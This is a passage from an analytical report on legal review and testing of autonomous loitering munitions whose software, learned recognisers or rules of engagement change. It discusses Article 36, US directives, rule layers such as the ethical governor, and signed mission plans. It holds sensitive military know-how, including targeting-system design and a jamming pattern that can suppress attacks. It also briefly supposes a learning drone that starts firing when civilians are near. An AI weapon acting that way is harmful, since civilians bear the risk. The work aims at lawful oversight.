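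More changes require new testing than require a new senior review. After the first operational tests, any further change to the system requires appropriate testing to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers are to use automated tools whenever feasible and to look for new operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For the loitering munition, the states might be flying to the area, searching, tracking and diving. A state transition matrix describes which states can follow which.

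The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much testing a change requires. Each new or revised state needs additional tests designed for it, and a change to the transitions may mean repeating operational tests on the whole system. For example, allowing the munition to go back from diving to searching adds no state, but could still require repeating those tests on the entire weapon.

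The clause on operating states does not mention learning. Retraining a recogniser could change which vehicles it labels as tanks without changing any state or transition. An engineer could argue that the learned weights are part of the system's status, so any retraining revises a state, but the directive does not settle this. The general requirement to test any change applies either way, but it is unclear whether testers must also map the retrained weapon's behaviour from the beginning.

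The Deputy Secretary's power to waive senior review in an urgent case covers only the directive's section on that review and the matching policy paragraph. The duty to conduct a legal review and the testing rules are in other parts of the directive, so under a waiver the services must still do that work, but senior officials don't check that it is complete.

### Weapons that go on learning

These triggers work best when engineers knowingly make a change. With in situ or online learning, a weapon learns in the field, so its behavior may change without any engineer intervening. Suppose a reusable armed drone records where its shots land and uses this to adjust its aim. After a month it no longer behaves as it did when lawyers reviewed it, although nobody has edited its software.

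Neither Article 36 nor the ICRC's list requires a person to make the modification, so lawyers can treat behaviour that the drone has learned like behaviour that engineers installed. Cambridge University Press, summarising Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* (2026), describes the duty to review as applying before a weapon is "developed, purchased or modified". The American army regulation less clearly covers learned behaviour, because McKee and Colclough describe its trigger as something that soldiers do to a system.

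Deciding when to review the drone is harder. Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, so the lawyers should finish before the fighting starts. They could try to foresee everything the drone might learn, but they would have to anticipate each situation an enemy could create and each adjustment the software could make in response. That is realistic only if engineers tightly restrict the learning. They could instead review the drone every few weeks, but between reviews it might attack someone in a way that nobody had examined.

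Periodic reviews can still be preventive if each one covers both the drone's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next. Engineers would then have to build limits that keep the drone within the behaviour reviewed. If it learned to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, it would be pursuing an approved goal more efficiently, and lawyers would not need to review it again. If it learned that it hit more targets by firing when civilians were nearby, it would pose a risk that the reviewers had not accepted. A fixed minimum distance from civilians could allow the first kind of learning and prevent the second.

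Australia's 2024 guide commits its reviewers to following an autonomous weapon throughout its life, including its time in service. Buchan disagrees with states and scholars who want continuous review, and wants lawyers to review a weapon again only after a material change. In practice the disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because somebody has to monitor a learning weapon constantly to notice when a change has become material.

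Jevglevskaja suggests dividing the work between a legal adviser close to the operation and the standing reviewers. The adviser could review minor or gradual adjustments that keep the weapon's behaviour within the scope of the last review. If the system's intended effects have changed, the adviser may lack the manufacturer's documents and the technical experts needed for a sound opinion. Jevglevskaja accepts that in an emergency there may be no time to involve the standing reviewers, but does not say who should decide then.

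Her division is hard to apply to a large fleet. If 400 drones each learn from their own flights, the army soon has 400 slightly different weapons, and a field lawyer cannot examine all of them. Engineers could program each drone to report when its behaviour has moved beyond a set limit. They could also collect the flight data, train one new version at a base and load it onto every drone. The drones would adapt somewhat more slowly, but the lawyers would again have a single version to review.

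### Reviewing functions instead of whole weapons

Legal reviews traditionally check whether a weapon complies with weapons law, which covers the weapon itself and includes rules such as the ban on poison. Targeting law governs each attack, and requires forces to attack only military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Reviewers used to leave these judgements to the soldier who would fire the weapon. Jevglevskaja explains that they cannot do this with an autonomous weapon, because its operator may not know when or where it will attack.

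Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, introduced a "functional" approach to this problem in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) and develops it at book length in Copeland (2024). Reviewers consider weapons law together with the targeting rules that apply to the weapon's autonomous functions. For the loitering munition, they might start with the recogniser, because it separates military vehicles from civilian ones. They would then examine the precautionary function that keeps the munition away from hospitals and the function that breaks off an attack when a bus drives into view. The software that saves battery power on the way to the area would probably need little legal attention.

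A review organised this way should also make updates easier to handle. If engineers changed only the battery software, lawyers could keep their findings on the recogniser. If engineers retrained the recogniser, the lawyers would know which findings to reopen and which targeting rule was at stake. They could not learn this from a file that only declared the whole munition lawful.

However, functions depend on one another. Jevglevskaja points out that an unstable platform can reduce a weapon's accuracy even if the target-recognition software works correctly. A battery update that made the munition fly lower and shake more could blur its pictures and make the unaltered recognition software less reliable. Lawyers who reviewed only the changed function would miss this unless engineers had checked how the change affected the others. Article 36 also requires a conclusion about the use of the weapon,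 so somebody still has to decide whether the findings on each function mean that the weapon as a whole can be used lawfully.

### Tanks covered in tyres

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium held in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. Engineers need to update the software, sometimes within hours, because the enemy will soon try another disguise. The participants considered when such an update requires a new legal review.

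The case against a new review is fairly strong. A tank covered in tyres is as lawful a target as a bare one. The weapon's task, warhead and permitted targets are the same, so its intended use has not changed. Its anticipated effects are also the same, if that means what the warhead does to a tank it hits. The Pentagon clearly expected updates of this kind, since its 2023 directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

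However, retraining may also change which other objects the weapon attacks. Suppose the old recogniser mistook one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank, and the new one mistakes one in 100 because it has learned to associate tyres with armour. In an area with 300 lorries, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.3 to three. If "anticipated effects" includes harm to civilians, as it should in a review that considers indiscriminate weapons, this is a substantial change, even though the specified target set is still "tanks".

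So the need for a new legal review depends more on the test results than on the retraining itself. Engineers should compare the old and new versions on tyre-covered tanks and on the civilian vehicles most likely to resemble them, such as breakdown trucks and lorries carrying scrap. If the error rates stay within the limits that the first review accepted, a lawyer can reasonably treat the update as covered by that review. If they exceed those limits, or if the first review set none, the weapon should go back to the reviewers. Under the British wording, it would go back in any case, because the ability to recognise disguised tanks is a new capability.

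A change could require a new senior policy review even if it did not require a new legal one. The directive includes expected countermeasures among its five features, and tyres are a countermeasure. An approval written for an enemy who uses camouflage and decoys probably covers tyres, but one written for undisguised vehicles might not.

The technique that engineers use to change a weapon is a poor guide to whether it needs another review. Without retraining anything, they could edit one number to lower the confidence that the recogniser needs before it labels an object as a tank. This might catch many of the disguised tanks, but it could also put more civilian vehicles at risk than careful retraining would. A rule that required legal review of every retrained model but of no change of setting could therefore miss the more dangerous update.

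### Three proposals for faster reviews

McKee and Colclough argue that the Army's central review office is a single point of failure and cannot keep up with the pace of invention in Ukraine. They propose three remedies, which the Army could combine.

One option is to let the legal advisers of fighting units carry out preliminary reviews. A brigade's lawyer might draft an opinion while soldiers were still experimenting with the weapon. Final approval would move up the chain of military lawyers as the weapon matured. During combat operations, lower levels would have more of the authority.

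The proposal has some legal support. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, and most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. But the adviser would be judging an update that their own commander wanted, perhaps while that commander's soldiers were under fire. Later approval by senior lawyers would reduce the pressure to approve it, if that approval came before the weapon was used.

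Buchan also doubts that a commander and legal adviser in the field would know enough about the technology, or about areas such as human rights law, to assess a complex AI system. Reviews would also be less consistent, since one brigade's lawyer might approve an update that another's refused. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the two lawyers might not learn of each other's opinions unless the Army shared them in a common register.

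Another proposal would delegate certain categories of review to the commanders and legal staff at a regional (theatre) headquarters. In one version, the central office would review the basic weapon once and the theatre headquarters would review modifications to it. McKee and Colclough also propose that the Army define a substantial modification more strictly and specify when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as one.

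Theatre lawyers would be more independent of the soldiers who requested an update, and every unit in the region would get the same answer, though two theatres could still disagree. Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each of ten updates raises the error rate on civilian vehicles by a tenth, each may look minor compared with the version before it, but together they raise the rate to about 2.6 times the original. Theatre lawyers should therefore compare each update with the version that the central office approved, rather than with the most recent one.

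The remaining proposal keeps the decision at the centre. A streamlined board in the National Security Law Division would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, using AI-assisted software to screen and rank requests. This best protects independence and consistency, because the same specialists would see every case and none of them would work for the unit that wanted the weapon. It does less to address the single point of failure, because even if the board put the tyre update first, it would still need a connection to the front and enough lawyers to handle requests from several units at once.

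The screening software would need checking as well. It would rank an update largely by what the unit wrote about it, so an engineer who described a lower confidence threshold as a "minor settings change" could send a dangerous update to the bottom of the list. This mistake would only cause delay if units had to wait for the board's answer before loading the update, but it would be a serious failure if they could load low-ranked updates in the meantime.

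The second proposal seems the most practical for the tyre update, provided that the central review states measurable limits. Theatre lawyers could then check within hours whether an update's test results fell within those limits, and send the update to the board if they didn't.

### When the law changes and the weapon does not

The ICRC's list of what to review also includes an existing weapon when a state has joined a treaty "which may affect the legality of the weapon". Buchan goes further and argues that a state must conduct a new review whenever its international obligations change, which would include changes in customary law and in how states interpret a treaty.

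The purpose of Article 36 supports reviewing a weapon again when the law changes. A review certifies that a weapon complies with the law that applies to the state, and the certificate is wrong once that law has changed. Commanders who rely on it could commit violations in good faith. It would also be odd if lawyers had to review a slightly modified weapon but could ignore an old one that a new treaty had restricted.

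The wording of the article suggests that a state need not review a weapon already in service. The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, and a munition that has been in service for ten years is going through none of these. A state that rejected the duty to review would still have to obey the new treaty, so it could not keep using a banned weapon merely because it had bought it before the ban.

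The text of Article 36 alone favors the view that it imposes no duty to review weapons again. The obligation to ensure respect for the law of war fills much of that gap, because a government can hardly ensure that its forces obey a new rule without checking which of its weapons the rule affects. That check can be short. If a new treaty limits only how weapons may attack towns, for example, lawyers have no reason to reopen their findings on unnecessary suffering.

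Customary law is harder to deal with because no signature or date marks when it changes. Two governments may disagree for years about whether a practice has become binding, and on Buchan's view a duty to review would begin at some uncertain point during that disagreement. An annual check of older weapons against recent legal developments would be a sensible precaution. Some states already consider likely changes in the law when they review a new weapon. Buchan regards this as policy, not a requirement of Article 36, and thinks these states do it to avoid paying for weapons they may soon be unable to use.

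If a state leaves a treaty, as five did with the Mine Ban Convention, its army needs a new review only before lifting a restriction that the earlier review imposed.

New rules of engagement do not change a state's international obligations, so they matter under Article 36 only if they lead to a changed weapon or a new way of using it.

### The triggers applied to changes A, B and C

The table applies the main triggers to the three changes to the loitering munition. The entries for the American rules assume the munition is American.

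| Trigger | A: wider distance around hospitals | B: hostile intent required | C: a person approves each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchan's material change | No | Yes | Probably |
| ICRC guide | Only if a new setting counts as a modification | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 2311.01: new or modified | Only if a new setting counts as a modification | Yes | Yes |
| Army Regulation 27-53: substantial change of use or effects | No | Yes, if hostile intent alone is enough; otherwise arguable | Probably |
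| Directive 3000.09: senior review | No | Probably | No, if no autonomous mode remains |
| Directive 3000.09: testing | A short check at most | Tests of how well it recognises intent | Tests of the waiting state, perhaps of the whole system |

Change A should need no new review if the distance is a setting in the mission file, because the first reviewers knew that the file's contents would vary. Before fielding the weapon, American officials must also verify that people can use it under rules of engagement that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable", and a wider distance around hospitals is easy to expect. But if engineers have to retrain the recogniser to apply the new distance, they have modified the weapon, and the literal wording of Directive 2311.01 covers that modification.

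The outcome would also differ if an order reduced the distance. Suppose the first legal opinion approved the munition on condition that it stayed at least 500 metres from hospitals. An operator could enter 1,000 metres without consulting anyone, but entering 300 metres would breach the condition. The file would load either way, so the software should refuse any value below the limit in the legal opinion.

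Change B needs a new review under almost any threshold, because the munition would have to assess intent as well as vehicle type. If hostile intent is an extra condition for attack, soldiers would now launch the munition believing it could assess intent, so a lawyer would have only a weak argument that the intended use has not changed substantially. If hostile intent alone is enough to permit an attack, the reviewers would also have to establish when a third force's vehicles are lawful targets, which the original review had no reason to consider.

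Change C simplifies part of the legal review, since a person again applies targeting law to each attack. Reviewers would instead have to examine the operator's screen and the radio link. If the new law is purely national, Article 36 does not require reviewers to check the weapon against it, though the changes engineers make to comply may still trigger a review. An American review would cover the national law directly.

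The munition leaves the senior review process only if no mode remains in which it is intended to work autonomously. If engineers add an approval button but keep the old mode for when the enemy jams the radio, the munition still counts as an autonomous weapon. If they remove the old mode, officials should document before formal development, and again before fielding, that the munition is now semi-autonomous. In either case, the new state in which the munition waits for approval would need testing, as would the transitions into and out of it.

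## Keeping the rules outside the learned component: designs and prototypes

Developers have good reason to keep rules out of the learned component, because retraining the recogniser can require a new legal review where changing a setting would not. In the usual design, the learned component proposes an action, such as diving at a particular vehicle, and the rule layer permits or blocks it. Developers can then add a rule by editing the layer, without changing the trained weights.

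When the rules are kept outside the learned component, editing them does not alter how well the camera recognises tanks, so the tests of the recogniser still count. Somebody has to check the edited rules, but they may be only a few pages long, and a lawyer and a programmer can read them together. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that software makers for American combat aircraft already use a related safeguard: runtime assurance monitors that keep an autonomy program within tested limits.

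### The ethical governor

The ethical governor is an early and influential rule layer for weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built it with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009 under a US Army contract. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that controls a drone and the parts that carry out its commands, and every proposal to use lethal force must pass through it.

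Each rule in the governor is a record that gives the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its source, a description in plain English, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. For example, the ban on attacks near cultural property has the condition "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". "Discriminated" means the drone has identified the target with enough confidence.

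Arkin's team expected the laws of war to change rarely and rules of engagement to change with each mission, so they stored the two separately. Planners can load new rules of engagement before a flight, but changing the stored laws requires two-key permission. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, notifies operators of rule changes and requires them to explicitly accept responsibility before using the system.

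When the drone proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns the sensor data, the mission map and the proposed action into yes-or-no statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It does this again for every proposal.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If the condition of even one is true, it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the planning software.
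3. It looks for an active obligation that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with acceptable damage to civilians. If no combination qualifies, it blocks the attack.

The obligation test blocks any attack that nobody has ordered, even if nobody has forbidden it, so the governor is stricter than a filter that checks only for prohibitions. Adding a rule can also make the governor less strict, because a new obligation may allow attacks that it used to block.

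The team described two simulated scenarios with an aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. To give the governor something to block, they set the flight software to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the mission allowed attacks. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points where the bomb would damage either building and selected one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

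These runs tested little beyond the logic. Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, and the weapon effects and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. Neither scenario included an enemy who deceived the sensors or a rule that changed between flights.

Change A shows why a reviewer would have to look beyond the list of rules. The governor's condition for hospitals would be something like "target near medical facility", and the program that produces this statement sets the distance that counts as "near". An engineer would implement the change by entering 1,000 metres in that program. The rule would read as before, so a lawyer who compared only the old and new lists of rules would find no difference.

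### Rules with exceptions and priorities

Rules of engagement have many exceptions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) is about language models that plan missions for networked military devices. It includes ten rules for guarding a checkpoint, each with an identifier and a priority level. One forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another limits the system to observing and reporting if noncombatants may be present. The rules are in ordinary English, and a second language model helps check the planning model's decisions, so the rules' effect depends on how the models interpret them.

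Defeasible deontic logic states such rules more exactly. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with what someone must or may do, and "defeasible" means that one rule can give way to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule typically holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. Priorities settle conflicts between rules. Applied to the munition, the checkpoint rule on hostile intent becomes r1 and r2 below, and r3 adds the protection of hospitals:

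- r1: vehicle ⇒ obliged not to strike
- r2: vehicle, hostile intent ⇒ permitted to strike
- r3: vehicle, near hospital ⇒ obliged not to strike
- Priorities: r2 > r1, r3 > r2

If a tank in an open field is about to fire, r2 overrides the general ban in r1 and the munition may strike. If the same tank is beside a hospital, r3 overrides r2 and the layer blocks the strike.

A programmer can easily add r3 but forget the priority "r3 > r2". When two rules conflict and neither has priority, the logic yields no conclusion, so it would neither forbid nor permit a strike on the tank beside the hospital. A layer that blocks only what the rules forbid would let that strike through, so it would be safer to require a positive permission for every strike.

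Rules that can only permit or block an action are also not enough for change C, the law that requires a person to approve each target. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a machine-readable format for rules that adds a third outcome, referring the decision to a person. Its example for planning coalition drone missions denies any autonomous use of force, requires escalation whenever the software designates a target, and logs overrides in a record that nobody can alter. The example accommodates rules of engagement from several countries without changing the format. An army that lent munitions to an ally could therefore replace the rules file and keep the software that reads it, but the example does not show that a weapon will follow the rules.

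### Adding a rule in the middle of a task

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of logic on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube between opposite cells of a nine-cell grid. The rules forbid the centre cell unless a sign is green. The sign turns green if the cube reaches a yellow cell without having crossed the centre. A learned model predicts where each push will leave the cube, and the planner discards any push that would break the rules.

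Over 400 runs, the robot followed the rules 64.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for a version that ignored them. Following the rules reduced the share of runs in which the cube reached its goal from 99.8% to 66.2%. Checking the rules added almost no delay, taking 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

The team also tried giving the planner a penalty for each violation, which it could accept in return for progress. On the centre-cell rule alone, compliance fell from 65.5% to 44.8%. Engineers who want a weapon to obey a prohibition should therefore have the layer block the action, because a planner that is only penalised will sometimes break the rule when the gain outweighs the penalty.

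In another experiment, the researchers added a rule early in each of 400 runs that required the cube to return to its starting cell. When the rule was added, the cube was in the centre in 152 runs. In 112 of those, a green sign had allowed it to be there, but the change switched the sign off. A backup rule for a robot already in breach directed the cube to the nearest legal cell, which got it out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

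A weapon could be in the same position if change B arrived while it was diving at a tank under the old rule. Somebody would have to decide in advance whether it should break off, and the lowest height at which it could do so safely. The old tests would not cover this, because under one fixed set of rules a permission never disappears during a dive.

New instructions can also conflict with old ones that are still in force. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) studies this problem with an AI agent whose user keeps changing her wishes, for example about sharing her health conditions with her children. The agent uses defeasible reasoning to resolve the conflicts. In an army, the newest order should not always take precedence, since a brigade commander cannot override a restriction from theatre headquarters with a later order. The rules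 file therefore needs to record who issued each rule and when.

### What survives a tightening change

If A is the set of actions the munition could take in a given situation, and F is the set of actions that at least one prohibition forbids, then the permitted set P is every action in A that is not in F. A new prohibition can add actions to F but not remove any, so the new permitted set P′ is a subset of P.

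If engineers have proved that every permitted strike lands inside the mission area, the proof still holds after a tightening change, because every strike in P′ was already in P. They do not have to repeat the proof, but they should check that the new code removes strikes and adds none. This argument applies to Change A as long as the larger circle around each hospital contains the old one.

The argument works only for claims about every permitted action. Much of the evidence about a weapon is narrower, because testers usually record what the weapon chose to do. If the old munition always attacked the nearest tank, testers may have watched 200 attacks on nearest tanks and none on any other. If an update then increases the minimum distance from hospitals and rules out the nearest tank, the munition would attack a farther one, a case the tests never covered.

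Other guarantees depend on at least one safe action existing, and removing actions can break them. For example, engineers may have shown that the munition can always reach an empty field to crash in when its battery runs out. In a small town, 500-metre exclusion circles around the hospitals might leave one such field, while 1,000-metre circles might leave none. The layer could not solve this by blocking every action, because a munition with an empty battery will come down somewhere even if the rules forbid it.

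A new prohibition can also clash with an existing obligation. Suppose the munition must destroy itself before the enemy can capture it, and a new rule forbids any detonation within 1,000 metres of a hospital. If the enemy is about to capture it 800 metres from a hospital, it cannot obey both rules. The proof that it obeys each rule separately does not establish which should take priority, so a commander has to choose.

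When a change loosens the rules, the old proof covers only the strikes that both the old and the new rules permit. If change B makes hostile intent alone sufficient for a strike, the old proof does not cover strikes on a third force's vehicles. Engineers can keep that proof for the other strikes and concentrate on the newly permitted ones.

A program can check whether a change tightens the rules by running the old and new versions on every combination of predicate values and listing each strike that the change newly permits. Counting prohibitions is not a reliable check, because rules can have exceptions. Ten yes-or-no predicates have 1,024 combinations, and even 20 have only about a million. The program would miss changes to what a predicate means, such as a new distance for what counts as near a hospital, so engineers have to check those separately.

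### When the rule is right and the facts are wrong

All of this assumes that the predicates are accurate. Suppose the hospital predicate misses 2% of hospitals. In a region with 150 hospitals, the rule would not protect three of them, even if the rule were perfect. If the cause is an outdated map, the munition will fail to recognize the same three on every flight until someone corrects the map. Change A would not help, because a hospital that is missing from the map has no circle to widen.

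A second source of information could reduce the number of missed hospitals. If a camera missed 10% of hospitals and its mistakes were independent of the map's, both would miss only 0.2%, or 0.3 hospitals in the region on average. In practice the mistakes probably overlap more than that. For example, a field hospital that opened yesterday in an unmarked school will be missing from the map and will look like a school to the camera.

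In the robot-arm experiment, compliance rose from 64.7% to 93% when Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position instead of a prediction. The average prediction error was 23% of a cell's width, and the worst 1% of errors exceeded a whole cell. Errors also triggered the backup rule unnecessarily. Of 129 orders to leave the forbidden cell, 68 came when the cube was outside it. A munition with similar errors would sometimes abandon lawful attacks as well as carry out forbidden ones.

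Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7% and also increased success. Armies can use margins in the same way when they know only roughly where a hospital is.

Even a numerical rule leaves room for interpretation. In the same recorded runs, the robot complied with the ban on the centre cell 94.8% of the time when the researchers judged by the centre of the cube, but only 65.5% when they counted its whole area. "Stay 1,000 metres from a hospital" is similarly ambiguous because an engineer could measure from the main building or the edge of the grounds, and to the aim point or the edge of the blast. Waldner and colleagues recommend supplying each rule with the exact measurement method its drafters intended.

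Change A reuses the hospital predicate, so the army can keep its evidence about how often that predicate is wrong. Change B requires a new predicate for hostile intent, so engineers would have to collect footage of crews preparing to fire, surrendering or driving past, get people to agree on the labels, and train and test a recogniser.

A recogniser that looks accurate could still perform badly. Suppose ten of 100 vehicles in an area show hostile intent. The recogniser correctly flags nine of them, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 90, or 4.5 on average. About one in three flagged vehicles would be an unlawful target under change B, even though the logical rule always worked correctly.

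The checkpoint rules partly address this by requiring the system to fall back on defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. This helps when the recogniser reports low confidence, but not when it is confidently wrong. The meaning of intent also depends on the setting. A gun turret turning towards a patrol is alarming at the front but may be routine in a repair yard. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* identifies three obstacles to machines that follow the laws of war: the rules are of many different kinds, their meaning varies, and applying them requires "global reasoning".

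Change C also adds a predicate, "a person has approved this target", but a digital signature can establish approval far more reliably than a camera can establish intent. If engineers considered only the length of the edit to the rule layer, B and C would seem about equally easy.

### Can proportionality be a rule?

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) show how a targeting system might apply proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Their design, which they have not built into a weapon, uses learned components for some of the estimates and explicit rules for the legal tests, so that investigators can later see why an attack passed those tests.

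The system lists the possible results of an attack, scores each one for military advantage and effect on civilians, and weights the scores by probability. If the effect on civilians is expressed as harm, the expected harm must not exceed the expected advantage multiplied by a coefficient p. For example, if an attack has a 70% chance of a harm score of 10 and a 30% chance of 40, the expected harm is 7 + 12 = 19. With an expected advantage of 50 and p set at 0.4, the limit is 20, so the attack passes.

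The paper's formula differs slightly and appears to contain a mistake. It uses a score for civilian well-being, which rises as harm falls, and passes an attack if the military advantage is no greater than p times that score. Taken literally, it would reject an attack for offering too much advantage. A human reader can tell what was intended from the surrounding text, but a rule layer would run the formula as written. Lawyers and engineers should therefore test even simple-looking encoded rules on cases with known answers.

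Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the scores is the main difficulty. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but they might disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The law allows reasonable commanders to reach different conclusions. The researchers suggest either writing a formula for the scores or training a model on scores that people have assigned to examples.

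A trained model would bring a learned component back into the legal test. In the example above, suppose the old model estimated another attack's expected harm at 22, above the limit of 20. If engineers retrained the model and the estimate fell to 18, the attack would pass although nobody had changed the rule. Military advantage can also change within days. A bridge that the enemy needs on Monday may be worthless to both sides by Wednesday, and a munition out of contact cannot receive that information.

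The ethical governor used a simpler method, a table that compared military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, with four levels of civilian damage. It allowed low damage at necessity level 2 and even high damage at level 5. A programmer could easily change one cell of the table, but that change could permit a category of attacks that no lawyer had considered.

Although the comparison can be written as a rule, the judgement that produces the numbers cannot, at least not in a form that would stay valid as the battle changed. It would be more practical for people to judge proportionality before launch and give the munition a stricter limit to check, such as not striking if it detects any civilian within the blast radius. This would block some lawful attacks, but rules of engagement may be stricter than the law. The framework of Zurek and colleagues permits this division, since a commander can delegate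 one test to the machine and keep the others. The limit would still depend on a predicate, the detection of civilians, and would not protect anyone the munition failed to detect.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A weapon's permissions can also change during a mission without any new order. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, considers a loitering munition that loses its data link and has poor satellite navigation and unclear sensor data. Its software correctly stops it from attacking. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link comes back for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as a single reading looks good, an enemy can influence when the munition fires by switching a jammer on and off.

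Oktenli proposes that permissions should shrink at once when a required condition fails, and return only after valid evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. Developers would follow a process in four parts:

- List what must be true for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, and show this list to the legal reviewers before fielding.
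- Write separate conditions for losing a permission and for regaining it.
- Tie each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the target track, model version or rules change before the weapon fires.
- Have testers attack the recovery process, for example with pulses of interference, and record how the permissions change over time.

Permissions lapse after a version change, which is especially useful for updating the rules. If change B reached a munition in flight, the munition would lose any attack permission gained under the old rules and would have to qualify again under the new ones.

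When a munition loses a permission, its permitted set tightens, so guarantees about every permitted action still hold. Regaining the permission loosens the set, but only back to one that the authorities have already approved. That approval covers the restored permission only if the conditions it was based on have returned.

An enemy that knows these rules could jam continuously to protect its forces. Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full authority when its evidence is poor does not defeat the jamming. He would instead still allow the munition to do other things, such as navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a safe area, and perhaps let it attack some kinds of target that several onboard sensors can identify independently.

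However, slow recovery makes jamming easier. If a munition needs 20 seconds of clean signals before it can attack again, a one-second pulse every 15 seconds will prevent it from attacking indefinitely, with the jammer on less than 7% of the time. A shorter waiting period would reduce this problem but increase the risk of firing on bad evidence. Oktenli therefore wants each type of weapon to have its own recovery rule, but he offers no test results that would help an army choose the waiting period.

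### Mission plans as signed, revocable documents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to establish who authorised the rules in a machine and how to withdraw those rules. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which each AI system is registered and has an identified legal person responsible for it. Signed electronic documents set out what the system may do, and software checks each action against them before the system acts.

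For armed forces, the main document is the mission plan. A planner drafts it in the usual format for military orders and adds programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with an exact rule that specifies a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and any notice it must give. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, and the register records that officer as the person who set its scope.

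The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the radio link is likely to fail. Four clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the drone, which checks every manoeuvre and blocks any the plan does not allow, with or without a link. Two more run on a computer elsewhere, which examines the drone's records once it reconnects. If a commander revokes the plan while the link is down, the drone stops acting under it when the link returns and the message arrives. Until then, only the limits already in the plan can end the drone's authority.

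This means a weapon can keep following old rules after an urgent change is signed. Suppose the loitering munition will be out of contact for the 40 minutes after launch, and its commander signs change B ten minutes into the flight. The munition will follow the old rules for another 30 minutes unless its plan expires sooner. A plan that expired 15 minutes after launch would cut that to five minutes, but the munition would spend the last 25 minutes of its flight without authority to attack.

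AULA also links a weapon's legal review to the registered state of its model. If the software finds that someone has retrained the model without authorisation, it can trigger a revocation, which would alert the army that the weapon in service was no longer the one its lawyers had reviewed. Documents can include a clause that applies the legislation in force at the time of each act. This would keep them current, but it would be risky to let a new statute change a weapon's behaviour before anyone had tested the result, since even a data-only update can cause failures.

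For some classes of attack, a plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. These approvals come from software that applies each officer's instructions, which the officer may have written well before the attack, so they might not satisfy change C. To comply with that law, the plan would have to refer each target to a named person and wait for an answer.

Blycha and colleagues describe several of AULA's safeguards as "design claims" and leave their formal specification to later work. They also list empirical validation among the open questions. A simulation is under way, but it will measure how harm changes as more AI agents join the register, not whether a chip in a drone reliably enforces a mission plan. They leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for another paper.

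## Which proofs and arguments survive a change

A proof about every strike that the rule layer permits still holds after a change that only tightens the rules. Most of the other evidence about the munition concerns its recogniser, its flight control and how they work together. Engineers can keep that evidence after an update only if they know which pieces of it depend on what they changed.

### Tracing a change through aviation software

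Developers of airliner software face this problem with every patch. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, they keep trace links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. After a change, they follow the links and repeat only the work the change affects. They record the result in a change impact analysis.

*Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), from the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, describes what such an analysis contains. Developers name the released version they are building on, summarise the changes, and list the problems they are fixing and any functions they are adding or switching on. They then consider eight kinds of item, including the tools, the processor, the configuration data, the interfaces, and the requirements and code. They should include parts that the change affects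 even if nobody edited them. For each item, they describe the effect and the work needed to meet the standard again. This guidance is not binding.

The American aerospace trade association AIA (2022) also separates direct changes from "affected areas", and grades changes from minor to substantial by their relative risk. It found that aviation's cybersecurity guidance treats impact analysis in a way that does not fit the established processes for software and hardware. A single patch may therefore need two analyses that do not match.

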